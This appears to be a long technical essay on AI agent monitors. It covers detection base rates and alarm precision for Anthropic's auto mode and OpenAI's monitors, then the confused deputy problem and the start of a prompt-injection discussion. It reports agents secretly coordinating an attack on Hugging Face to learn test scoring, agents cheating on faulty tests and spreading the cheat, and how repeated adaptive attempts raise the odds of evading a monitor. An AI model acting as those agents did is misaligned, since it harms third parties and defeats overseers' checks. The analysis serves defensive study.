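On these assumptions, the response to an alarm matters more than Apollo's improvement to the monitor. An attacker who can try ten times without consequences is far more likely to get past the revised monitor than an attacker with one attempt is to get past the old one. To hold the risk of a successful attack to 7 percent over ten such attempts, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.7 percent, a tenth of what Apollo measured.

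The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. The 7 percent miss rate is an average over many different attacks, some of which the monitor may miss nearly every time and others almost never. If 7 attacks in 100 always get through and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it ten times still has only a 7 percent chance of success. The 52 percent figure applies to an attacker who draws a new attack each time. A monitor that keeps a record of blocked commands could also lower the risk, since an agent that has just had two dangerous commands blocked deserves more suspicion on its third.

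An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to evade a detector. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found that attacking models that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that record won none, though both had up to 15 attempts per contest. Such an attacker's later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so a miss rate measured on single attempts will understate the danger. A misaligned agent could learn this way from the reasons auto mode gives when it blocks an action.

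If attempts are independent and Apollo's miss rate applies, an agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at least once before it reaches auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row, and a 77 percent chance before it reaches the limit of twenty blocks in a session. The limit of twenty is therefore weak protection against an agent that is trying to do harm, though it suits one that occasionally oversteps during a long job.

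When an interactive session reaches a limit, the decision passes to a person, and people are poor at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode's monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Users who take over after three blocks have been warned, unlike the testers, so they may well look more carefully, but they may still miss commands the monitor would have caught.

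Ending the session at the first alarm would avoid this, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. If all of those sessions ended early, engineers would probably look for ways to turn the monitor off, unless most of the blocks were correct.

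## Base rates: what an alarm is worth

Whether most of the blocks at Gusto were correct depends partly on how often agents there attempt anything dangerous. This frequency is the base rate, the share of all watched events that are harmful, and no test of the monitor can reveal it. When harmful events are rare, even a detector that seldom flags a harmless event can raise mostly false alarms, because it examines so many harmless events.

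Axelsson illustrates the problem with a medical test. The test is right for 99 percent of people who have a disease and 99 percent of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are ill and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result to 1 percent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. A patient with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

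### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. To calculate it, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* events, *Nb* are harmful, and the detector raises *Nbd* true alarms. The other *N*(1 − *b*) events are harmless, and the detector raises *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms removes *N*:

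precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, which here turns the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. Axelsson calls the result the Bayesian detection rate.

The ratio of true to false alarms is often easier to work with. It equals *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/*f*, where the first factor is the odds that an event is harmful before the detector examines it, and the second is how much an alarm should raise those odds. If a detector catches 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events, an alarm multiplies the odds by 80, so odds of 1 to 100,000 become 1 to 1,250. For half of all alarms to be true, the false alarm rate *f* has to be about as small as the base rate *b*, or smaller if the detector misses many attacks.

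### Axelsson's small site

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a few tens of workstations and a single security officer who probably had other duties. He estimated that the site would have a million audit records and about two attempted intrusions a day. He had found in an earlier study that an average intrusion affects about ten records. So about 20 of the million records would be part of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The calculation is easier to follow if we group the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions.

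| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% |

Missing nearly a third of intrusions makes a detector only slightly less precise, but a detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand is almost useless to the officer, even if it never misses an intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on intrusion detection was how well a detector could suppress false alarms.

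Events that raise no alarm, by contrast, are nearly always benign. With a detection rate of 70 percent, only about 6 in a million of them are intrusions. This is mostly because intrusions are rare, since the figure would be only 20 in a million without a detector.

Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests, using the most favorable figure wherever a test gave a range. The anomaly detectors that Helman and Liepins examined in 1993 had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best entrant in the first DARPA evaluation and two of the methods that Warrender and colleagues tried on system calls in 1999 came close to what he required. Several other detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between 15 percent and 0.15 percent of their alarms would be true. Lippmann and colleagues scored the DARPA entrants at ten false alarms a day. At that setting, at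 most two of every twelve alarms at Axelsson's site would be true.

He suspected that the DARPA results were too favourable, because the attacks changed between training and testing but the harmless traffic did not. He also acknowledged that his own base rate was a guess that nobody had checked by measurement. He had modelled one kind of intrusion and assumed that each one takes up a single event, whereas someone using a stolen account might leave many more traces. He stressed that proving detectors could never meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

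His general argument does not depend on the exact numbers, however. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would log more activity, while intrusions would probably not increase as fast.

### The same calculation for auto mode

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's monitor in March 2026. The monitor blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17 percent of the 52 real dangerous actions, mostly because it misjudged the user's consent. Anthropic did not publish a base rate, so the following table shows what would happen in a million actions at several assumed base rates.

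| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from one row to the next. Whether a block probably prevented a disaster or was almost certainly a mistake therefore depends on the base rate, which nobody has published.

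With nine misses in 52, the 95 percent interval for the true miss rate is about 9 to 30 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision varies only from 15 to 19 percent across that interval, but the number of dangerous actions that get through varies from about 90 to 300 per million actions. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate affects precision more. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions are compatible with a precision of 13 to 22 percent, assuming other companies' agents do the same sort of work as Anthropic's.

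Axelsson's difficulty in deciding what counts as one event also arises here. A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent is per action, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If mistakes are independent, a session with 100 harmless actions has a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. With 26 actions, the chance is 10 percent.

That last figure happens to match the share of Gusto's sessions that include a block. Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". It is weak evidence, because false alarms alone could produce the same figure if the monitor reviewed about 26 actions in a typical session. Gusto's blocks may well have been mostly correct, but somebody would have to check a sample of them to show this.

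### A second look

The 0.4 percent false alarm rate comes from a two-stage design, which Axelsson's security officer did not have. Anthropic explains that the model behind auto mode's monitor first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4 percent and the miss rate rose to 17 percent.

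By Bayes' theorem, an alarm from the first stage multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 93.4/8.5, or about 11. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is then only about 1 percent. The second stage upholds about 89 percent of the true alarms but less than 5 percent of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by a further 19 or so and raises precision to 17 percent. In a million actions, it clears about 81,000 false alarms but also releases about 104 dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

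In Axelsson's account, a person had to take the second look, and no officer could have read 86,000 flagged actions. A language model needs little compute for the second look, because it reasons only about the small share of actions that the first stage flags and has already processed nearly all of the text. OpenAI's layered system follows a similar principle.

Each further stage helps less, however. A stage that only reviews alarms can't catch a dangerous action that an earlier stage let through, so the misses accumulate. Three stages that each confirm 90 percent of the true alarms they receive will together confirm only 73 percent. Each new stage also has to assess the evidence better than the last, or it will dismiss true alarms about as often as false ones.

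Designers can also raise the base rate among the actions the monitor examines. Auto mode does this by letting routine file operations skip the monitor, because they can rarely do lasting damage. If four-fifths of all actions were routine and none of those were dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 200 among the rest. With unchanged error rates, precision would rise from 17 to 51 percent. The error rates would probably get worse, though, because the easy cases would be gone. Any harm among the skipped actions would also pass without review.

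### The cost of a false alarm

Low precision matters less when false alarms do little harm. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. At a precision of 17 percent, the monitor blocks about five harmless actions for every dangerous one, so blocking is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents is worse than about five retries. At 0.2 percent, the harm would have to be worse than about 480 retries, and losing a production database is easily worse than that.

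This is probably the largest difference from classical intrusion detection, where an alarm usually meant work for a person. Axelsson's conclusion that a precision of 2 percent makes a detector worthless would be wrong for auto mode, at least while the agent can resolve the alarms itself.

False alarms from other monitors take more work to handle. OpenAI offers companies that build products on its models a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The alert may not include a reason, and because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may already be complete when the alert arrives. A false alarm could take someone an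 hour to check and lose several hours of the agent's work. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and that caution is sensible at any realistic base rate.

### Counting alarms without knowing the misses

In March 2026, OpenAI published counts from the monitor it used to review its employees' coding agents. The monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

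These counts put an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If there were 20 million trajectories and all 1,000 alerts were false, the monitor would have raised false alarms of this severity on only 1 in 20,000 trajectories. That is far below auto mode's 0.4 percent, although the comparison is rough because auto mode's figure is for single actions and includes every block. The monitor's rate has to be lower because its alerts call in a person, while a false block only makes the agent retry.

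The counts are much less informative about misses, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not measure the miss rate. That would require knowing about harmful trajectories that the monitor had passed. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, but employees report only what they notice.

Reading unflagged trajectories at random does not help much either, because harmful ones are rare. If 1 in 100,000 contained something harmful, a reviewer who read a thousand would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 300,000. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the monitor on invented attacks, and by October OpenAI was using simulated attacks and recorded incidents alongside audits of current traffic. But the result then depends on how closely the invented attacks resemble the harm the developer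 is worried about.

The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. Tens of millions of trajectories without an alert are strong evidence that attempts at serious sabotage are very rare if the monitor would catch most such attempts, but very weak evidence if it would catch hardly any.

### The person who reads the alarms

Axelsson thought that low precision would teach his security officer to ignore the detector long before there were too many alarms to investigate, even at one or two false alarms a day. Nobody had tested this on intrusion detection, so he was guessing from studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He also mentioned security advice, dating back to 1948, that an intruder should try to get past an electronic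 alarm while a site is operating normally, because the guards are then used to false alarms and less likely to react.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95 percent of an intrusion detector's alarms are false, and cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Even by then, few researchers had run quantitative experiments on security analysts, and the paper introduced a platform and a set of real alarms for such experiments.

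Claude Code's permission prompts are an extreme case of the problem, because they appear whether or not a command is dangerous, so their precision as alarms is no better than the base rate. Users approved nearly all the prompts, but Anthropic found that they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they could object when a question seemed worth considering. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

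Anthropic's study of paid testers is more direct evidence. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the planted commands, while the monitor caught 89 percent. The published counts also show how much their catches overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the monitor objected would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, only six more than the monitor alone. If people and monitors made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, not six. The commands that were hard for the monitor were apparently hard for people too.

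The 13.6 percent figure may not reflect human vigilance in general. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more attentive than usual. The fall in their refusal rate over a long session fits Axelsson's guess, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start.

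More seriously, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the monitor in this study. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The earlier false alarm rate of 0.4 percent suggests that this monitor came nowhere near blocking everything, but that figure comes from different traffic and an earlier version. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The monitor's advantage is large enough that it would probably hold in a more neutral test with clearly dangerous commands like these. It is less certain to hold against a careful engineer reviewing a few important changes.

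Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Both percentages are low for flagged sessions, though the system may have flagged many of them for lesser harms or other reasons.

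The decline in attention does not seem to carry over to the monitor, which blocked the same share of dangerous commands at the end of long sessions as at the beginning. So the older worry about ignored alarms applies mainly where a person takes over, and that is where precision needs to be high. A person takes over, for example, after auto mode's third block in a row or when OpenAI's monitor calls in a reviewer.

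### Misconduct among copies of one model

Axelsson assumed that each site has a fixed base rate, with a couple of unrelated intrusions a day. But copies of one language model share their training, and often their task, so their misconduct may come in bursts.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 sessions a day with a monitor that catches 83 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones. On average, one session in 1,000 is harmful. If harmful sessions occur independently, there is about one a day, along with about four false alarms, and nobody can tell them apart without investigating. If instead all copies of the model behave well for 999 days and all misbehave on the thousandth, the base rate over the whole period is the same, and so is the precision, at 17 percent. But the company would see about four alarms on each ordinary day and about 830 on the bad one, so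 anyone who counted them would know which were real.

The real world lies somewhere between these cases, though one incident came surprisingly close to the second. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

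The 700 agents were at most a few percent of all those launched. But among the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Participation had been about 20 percent until one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An average rate for the whole test would have been a very poor guide to what any agent on that board was about to do.

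The investigation cannot separate the possible causes. The agents had nearly identical training, many had unknowingly received tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they could persuade and help one another. Wijk and colleagues also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The broad counts are probably sound, but explanations of why particular agents joined are less reliable.

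Experiments can isolate one of these causes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

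In one experiment, an AI reviewer examined each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it also cheated. A monitor that blocks an action but leaves traces of it in shared files may therefore stop one violation and still let the idea spread. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat did help, especially if it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

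Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Within three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that is easy to cheat on would increase cheating among both agents and their neighbours. The experiments that varied only what an agent saw are better evidence of contagion.

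These results do not apply to every model or situation. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Some models had a strong tendency to copy, but it did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules once they moved on to a second problem.

Someone reading alarms should therefore adjust the base rate to the circumstances. With auto mode's error rates, an alarm about an agent would be true about 81 percent of the time in a group where 2 percent misbehave, and more than 99 percent of the time in a group where 44 percent do. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because Vaid's cheats are not the dangerous actions that auto mode looks for. But a reviewer who has just confirmed one violation has good reason to take the next alarm from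 the same group much more seriously.

A confirmed violation by one copy of a model is also evidence about copies that have raised no alarm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has a bad habit. A model with the habit would misbehave in 1 in 100 sessions of a certain kind, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a model without it. An investigator picks one such session at random and confirms that the model misbehaved. That result is a thousand times more likely if the model has the habit, so the odds of the habit rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1. The expected rate of misbehaviour for every other copy in that kind of session rises from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 110. Catching a burglar in one office gives the police much less evidence about the visitors to other offices.

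How much a developer can learn from a catch depends on how hard they searched for it. Finding only that one case in a million such sessions would be reassuring, because even a model without the habit would have produced about ten. The monitor may also have missed other cases, and its misses are likely to be correlated too. A developer can resolve much of this uncertainty by putting many copies of the model in the situation where the first one misbehaved and counting how many do the same.

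## The confused deputy: authority misused on another's behalf

Error rates and base rates matter because a detector has to tell harmful events from harmless ones. In the late 1970s, a user of a commercial computer destroyed its owner's billing records through steps that the system permitted and that looked largely routine. Both the cause and the remedy lay in how the system gave programs permission to act.

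### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story, which he calls "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had installed a compiler for its customers in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output gave the compiler the name of a file to write it to.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT, which was in SYSX too. The company therefore gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The billing file, BILL, was in the same directory.

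One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked its permissions, found the licence and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Every permission check passed, and no component was malicious or broken. The compiler wrote the output where the user had asked, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

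He considered and rejected several checks the compiler might have made. It could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. A ban on writing to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when they wrote it but became unsafe when Tymshare added the licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote to a file.

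### Authority from two sources

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. One was the user, because a program could do whatever the person running it could do, and the other was the compiler's licence. The compiler needed the user's authority to write debugging output and the licence to write statistics, but it could not specify which one a request should draw on. The operating system therefore allowed a write if either source permitted it.

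| Authority | May write to STAT | May write to BILL | May write to the user's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | No | No | Yes |
| The compiler's licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both together, as the system checked them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the system had judged the debugging output by the user's authority alone, the request to write to BILL would have failed.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define a deputy as a program that must manage authority from several sources. It becomes a confused deputy when a party with less authority leads it to misuse its own authority on that party's behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) breaks the idea into four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of the request.

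These four conditions fit the loss of the bills, but they also fit the compiler's writing of statistics. The user could not write to STAT, but the compiler could, and it did so because the user ran it. This was not an attack, because Tymshare had granted the licence for this purpose. The definition therefore needs the word "misuse". Miller and colleagues write that the compiler used its authority for the wrong purpose. A list of permissions does not record purposes, so every check could pass.

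If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to STAT, rather than to the whole directory, it would have protected the billing information. But a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics using a permission it needed. Hardy warns anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities to remember this.

### Impersonation, stolen passwords and bugs

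An impersonator makes the system mistake him for someone else, but Tymshare's operating system correctly identified who was running the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a confused deputy attack as one in which the system has identified the user correctly but the user lacks permission for what the deputy does. A thief with a stolen password can use the owner's authority however he likes until the owner changes the password. The user at Tymshare never held the compiler's licence and could benefit from it only through what the compiler did. Stricter login checks and new passwords would not have helped.

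The line between a confused deputy and an ordinary software bug is less clear. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, acknowledges that the term could cover most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, because the vulnerable program already has permission to do what the attacker makes it do. One test is whether the program did what its programmers specified. A program that lets an outsider's input overwrite its own memory did not, and its programmers can fix it without changing anyone's permissions. Hardy's compiler followed its specification and became dangerous only when combined with the licence.

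### Forged requests on the web

Cross-site request forgery, a common attack on websites, is a good test of the definition because it involves neither compilers nor files. When a user logs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. If the user then visits a malicious page, that page may make the browser send the bank a transfer request. The browser attaches the cookie, and an unprotected site will make the transfer.

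The deputy here is the browser. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* explains that websites treat the browser as acting for the user. The malicious page's author has no authority over the user's account, but the page makes the browser use the user's authority for a purpose the user never intended. Valsorda (2025) points out in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* that the attacker doesn't know the user's cookies, so the attack does not involve a stolen credential.

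The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *Cookies* (2025) attributes the problem to separating designation from authorisation. The web address designates what to act on and the cookie authorises the action, so an attacker can supply the address while the browser supplies the cookie. Similarly, at Tymshare, the user supplied a file name and the compiler's licence supplied the permission.

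Websites have traditionally defended against this by putting an unpredictable value in their forms and rejecting requests that lack it. Valsorda now recommends relying mainly on a label, available in all major browsers since 2023, that shows whether a request came from one of the site's own pages. Browser makers also tried to withhold cookies from many cross-site requests by default, but this mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially those that let people log in through another service.

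These defences either let the site see where a request came from or keep the user's authority out of the request, so none of them depends on whether a transfer looks suspicious. MITRE's general advice is similar, that an intermediary should pass on the identity of whoever started a request. But that would not have been enough at Tymshare, because if the system had judged everything the compiler did by the user's authority, the compiler could not have recorded its statistics.

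### A name that carries its own permission

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, so an attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also required permission. The rules were already hard to manage. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created holes in previously secure programs, and new restrictions broke working ones.

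Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program can get a capability for an existing file only from somebody who already has one. In the compiler's case, Tymshare would supply a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who knew BILL's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write to it.

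This removes the ambiguity because the operating system never has to take a bare name and search for any permission that fits. It also protects STAT, because the user cannot direct the compiler's debugging output to that file, even though the compiler still has the right to write to it.

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) applies the idea to a word processor. When a user picks a document from a list, the operating system normally gives the program the document's name, and the program can then open any file the user can open. The system could instead open the chosen document itself and give the program access to that document alone. The user would still pick a document from a list, but that choice would also grant the permission. The essay contrasts this with asking people to confirm each access, which soon teaches them to say yes without thinking. Users of Claude Code came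 to approve its permission prompts in much the same way.

Hardy had a stake in capabilities because he worked for Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, used them throughout. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones without capabilities and performed very well. He gives no measurements, but his argument about the compiler doesn't depend on them.

### Capabilities against access lists

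Most operating systems use access lists, which record who may use each resource. Textbooks often use a table to compare access lists with capabilities. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column, and the capabilities a program holds are one row. Since the rows and columns contain the same information, many people concluded that the two approaches were equivalent.

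Miller and colleagues call this a myth. The table shows who has which permissions at one moment, but not how permissions change or how a program refers to a resource. With access lists, a program needs a separate way to name resources, such as file names, so the name and the permission can come from different parties. In the most thorough capability systems, whoever can name a resource also has the right to use it, a property Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority". They argue that access lists can never have this property. In practice, access lists also rely on ambient authority, which takes effect without the program selecting it, as the compiler's licence did.

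They do not claim that capabilities make every deputy safe. A program that holds several keys and tries each one until one works can still misuse its authority, so programmers have to keep track of what each key is for. Their strongest claim is that if names and permissions are inseparable, attackers cannot name a resource they are not allowed to use.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) examined these claims mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a certain level of authority, then gave it two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks authority when code writes to a location. Under capabilities, it checks earlier, when code obtains a reference that would let it write there.

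Rajani and colleagues proved that access control allows every step that capabilities allow, and some that capabilities block. The two systems therefore differ, as Miller and colleagues had argued less formally. Both require code to have sufficient authority to write to a location. But under access control, for example, code may store a reference to a location that it has no right to change, while under capabilities it can't obtain the reference.

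The second part of the work defines when a program is free from confused deputy attacks. Suppose that an attacker's code runs as part of a program, which finishes with the value *v* in location *r*. There is no attack on *r* if at least one of these statements is true:

1. The program would have left *v* in *r* whatever code the attacker had run.
2. The attacker could have written *v* to *r* directly.

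A program is free from confused deputy attacks if it passes this test for any code the attacker might run and every location he wants to change. It passes if the attacker has no influence on the result or could make the change without a deputy.

Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities stop the attack on the compiler but not three other attacks. They also examined two forms of provenance tracking, in which the system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write the value to a location that needs more trusted data.

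| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied data only | Tracking all influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A value that the deputy copies to a protected location | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| A condition that determines which value the deputy writes | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped |
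| A value that the deputy writes using a reference already in memory | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

In the last three cases, the deputy already has the capability it uses, and the attacker influences only what it writes. Capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a capability for a location the attacker wants to change. But Rajani and colleagues say that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Applied strictly to Hardy's case, they would remove the compiler's capability for STAT, which his remedy depends on.

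Tracking all influences stops every attack in this language without such restrictions, but it slows programs down and blocks some harmless ones, including programs in which no attacker takes part.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Rajani and colleagues use a broader definition. Their test would treat even the compiler's normal statistics as an attack, since the user's program determines which language features the compiler counts. They noticed the same problem with bills, which should depend on what the user compiles. Their solution lets programmers mark code as "endorsed" if it is meant to accept an outsider's influence, and excludes that code from the test. Capabilities can therefore control where a deputy writes on a user's behalf, but someone still has to decide how much the user may influence what it writes elsewhere.

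### Later proofs

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, call capabilities the classic solution but consider tracking influence less error-prone. Their example is a simplified version of attacks that cost cryptocurrency services millions of dollars. A customer of a token exchange is supposed to supply a function that collects the customer's payment. An attacker instead supplies the exchange's own payout function, so the exchange pays him rather than charging him. In their design, the exchange marks the call as untrusted because the customer chose the function, and the payout function rejects untrusted calls.

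A proof verified with Lean, a program that checks proofs, shows that an attacker who misdescribes his functions gains nothing over one who follows the language's rules. The language's checks run only in code that the attacker does not control. This matters on a blockchain or any other open network, where nobody can force an attacker's program to check itself.

Gallo (2026) proves a more general result in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*. Let *C*(*q*) be the set of actions that a request *q* has authority for, and *C*(*e*) the set allowed at a later effect *e*. If authority never grows at any step between them, then *C*(*e*) ⊆ *C*(*q*), so the effect cannot use authority that the request lacked. The proof chains the steps together.

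Meeting its conditions is much harder. The system must record every way a request can influence a protected action, and check authority before the action takes effect. Any step that deliberately adds authority needs separate approval and falls outside the guarantee. Hardy's compiler takes such a step every time it records statistics for a user who cannot write to STAT.

### What a detector could have seen

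A detector at Tymshare would have had little evidence that anything was wrong. The compiler started, opened a file in SYSX and wrote to it, as it did whenever it recorded statistics, so a detector that learned sequences of system calls would probably have found nothing unusual. One that also checked file names, like the detector Mutz and colleagues built, might have flagged BILL. If the user had named STAT instead, the file name would have been normal too, and the only oddity might have been that the compiler opened it twice. A forged bank transfer can look just as ordinary, because it comes from the customer's own browser with a valid cookie.

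To judge the compiler's request correctly, a detector would have needed to know whether the file name came from the user or from the compiler's own code. The operating system did not receive that information, so its records would not have contained it. The solution was therefore to change how programs pass authority to one another rather than to monitor them more closely. Once a system tracks whose authority a request should use, a fixed rule can refuse the request before any damage occurs, without anyone having to judge whether it looks suspicious.

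This fix is incomplete when a deputy has to act on what an outsider writes. The deputy may use the right capability on the right file and still do harm, because the attacker controls the content. Prompt injection also works through content that an agent has to read to do its job.

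## Language models and their monitors as deputies

An agent that summarises a web page has to read all of it, including any text an attacker has hidden there. If the hidden text asks for the user's private files, the agent may send them, using access that the user granted for other work. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles Hardy's case because someone without authority makes a request and a program with authority carries it out. Hardy could fix the compiler by having each file arrive with its own permission, but it is much less clear where to make such a change in a language model.

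### Why prompt injection is harder to cure than SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and many security engineers assumed that it described a new form of SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the visitor can change what the command does by typing a fragment of SQL. The website can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

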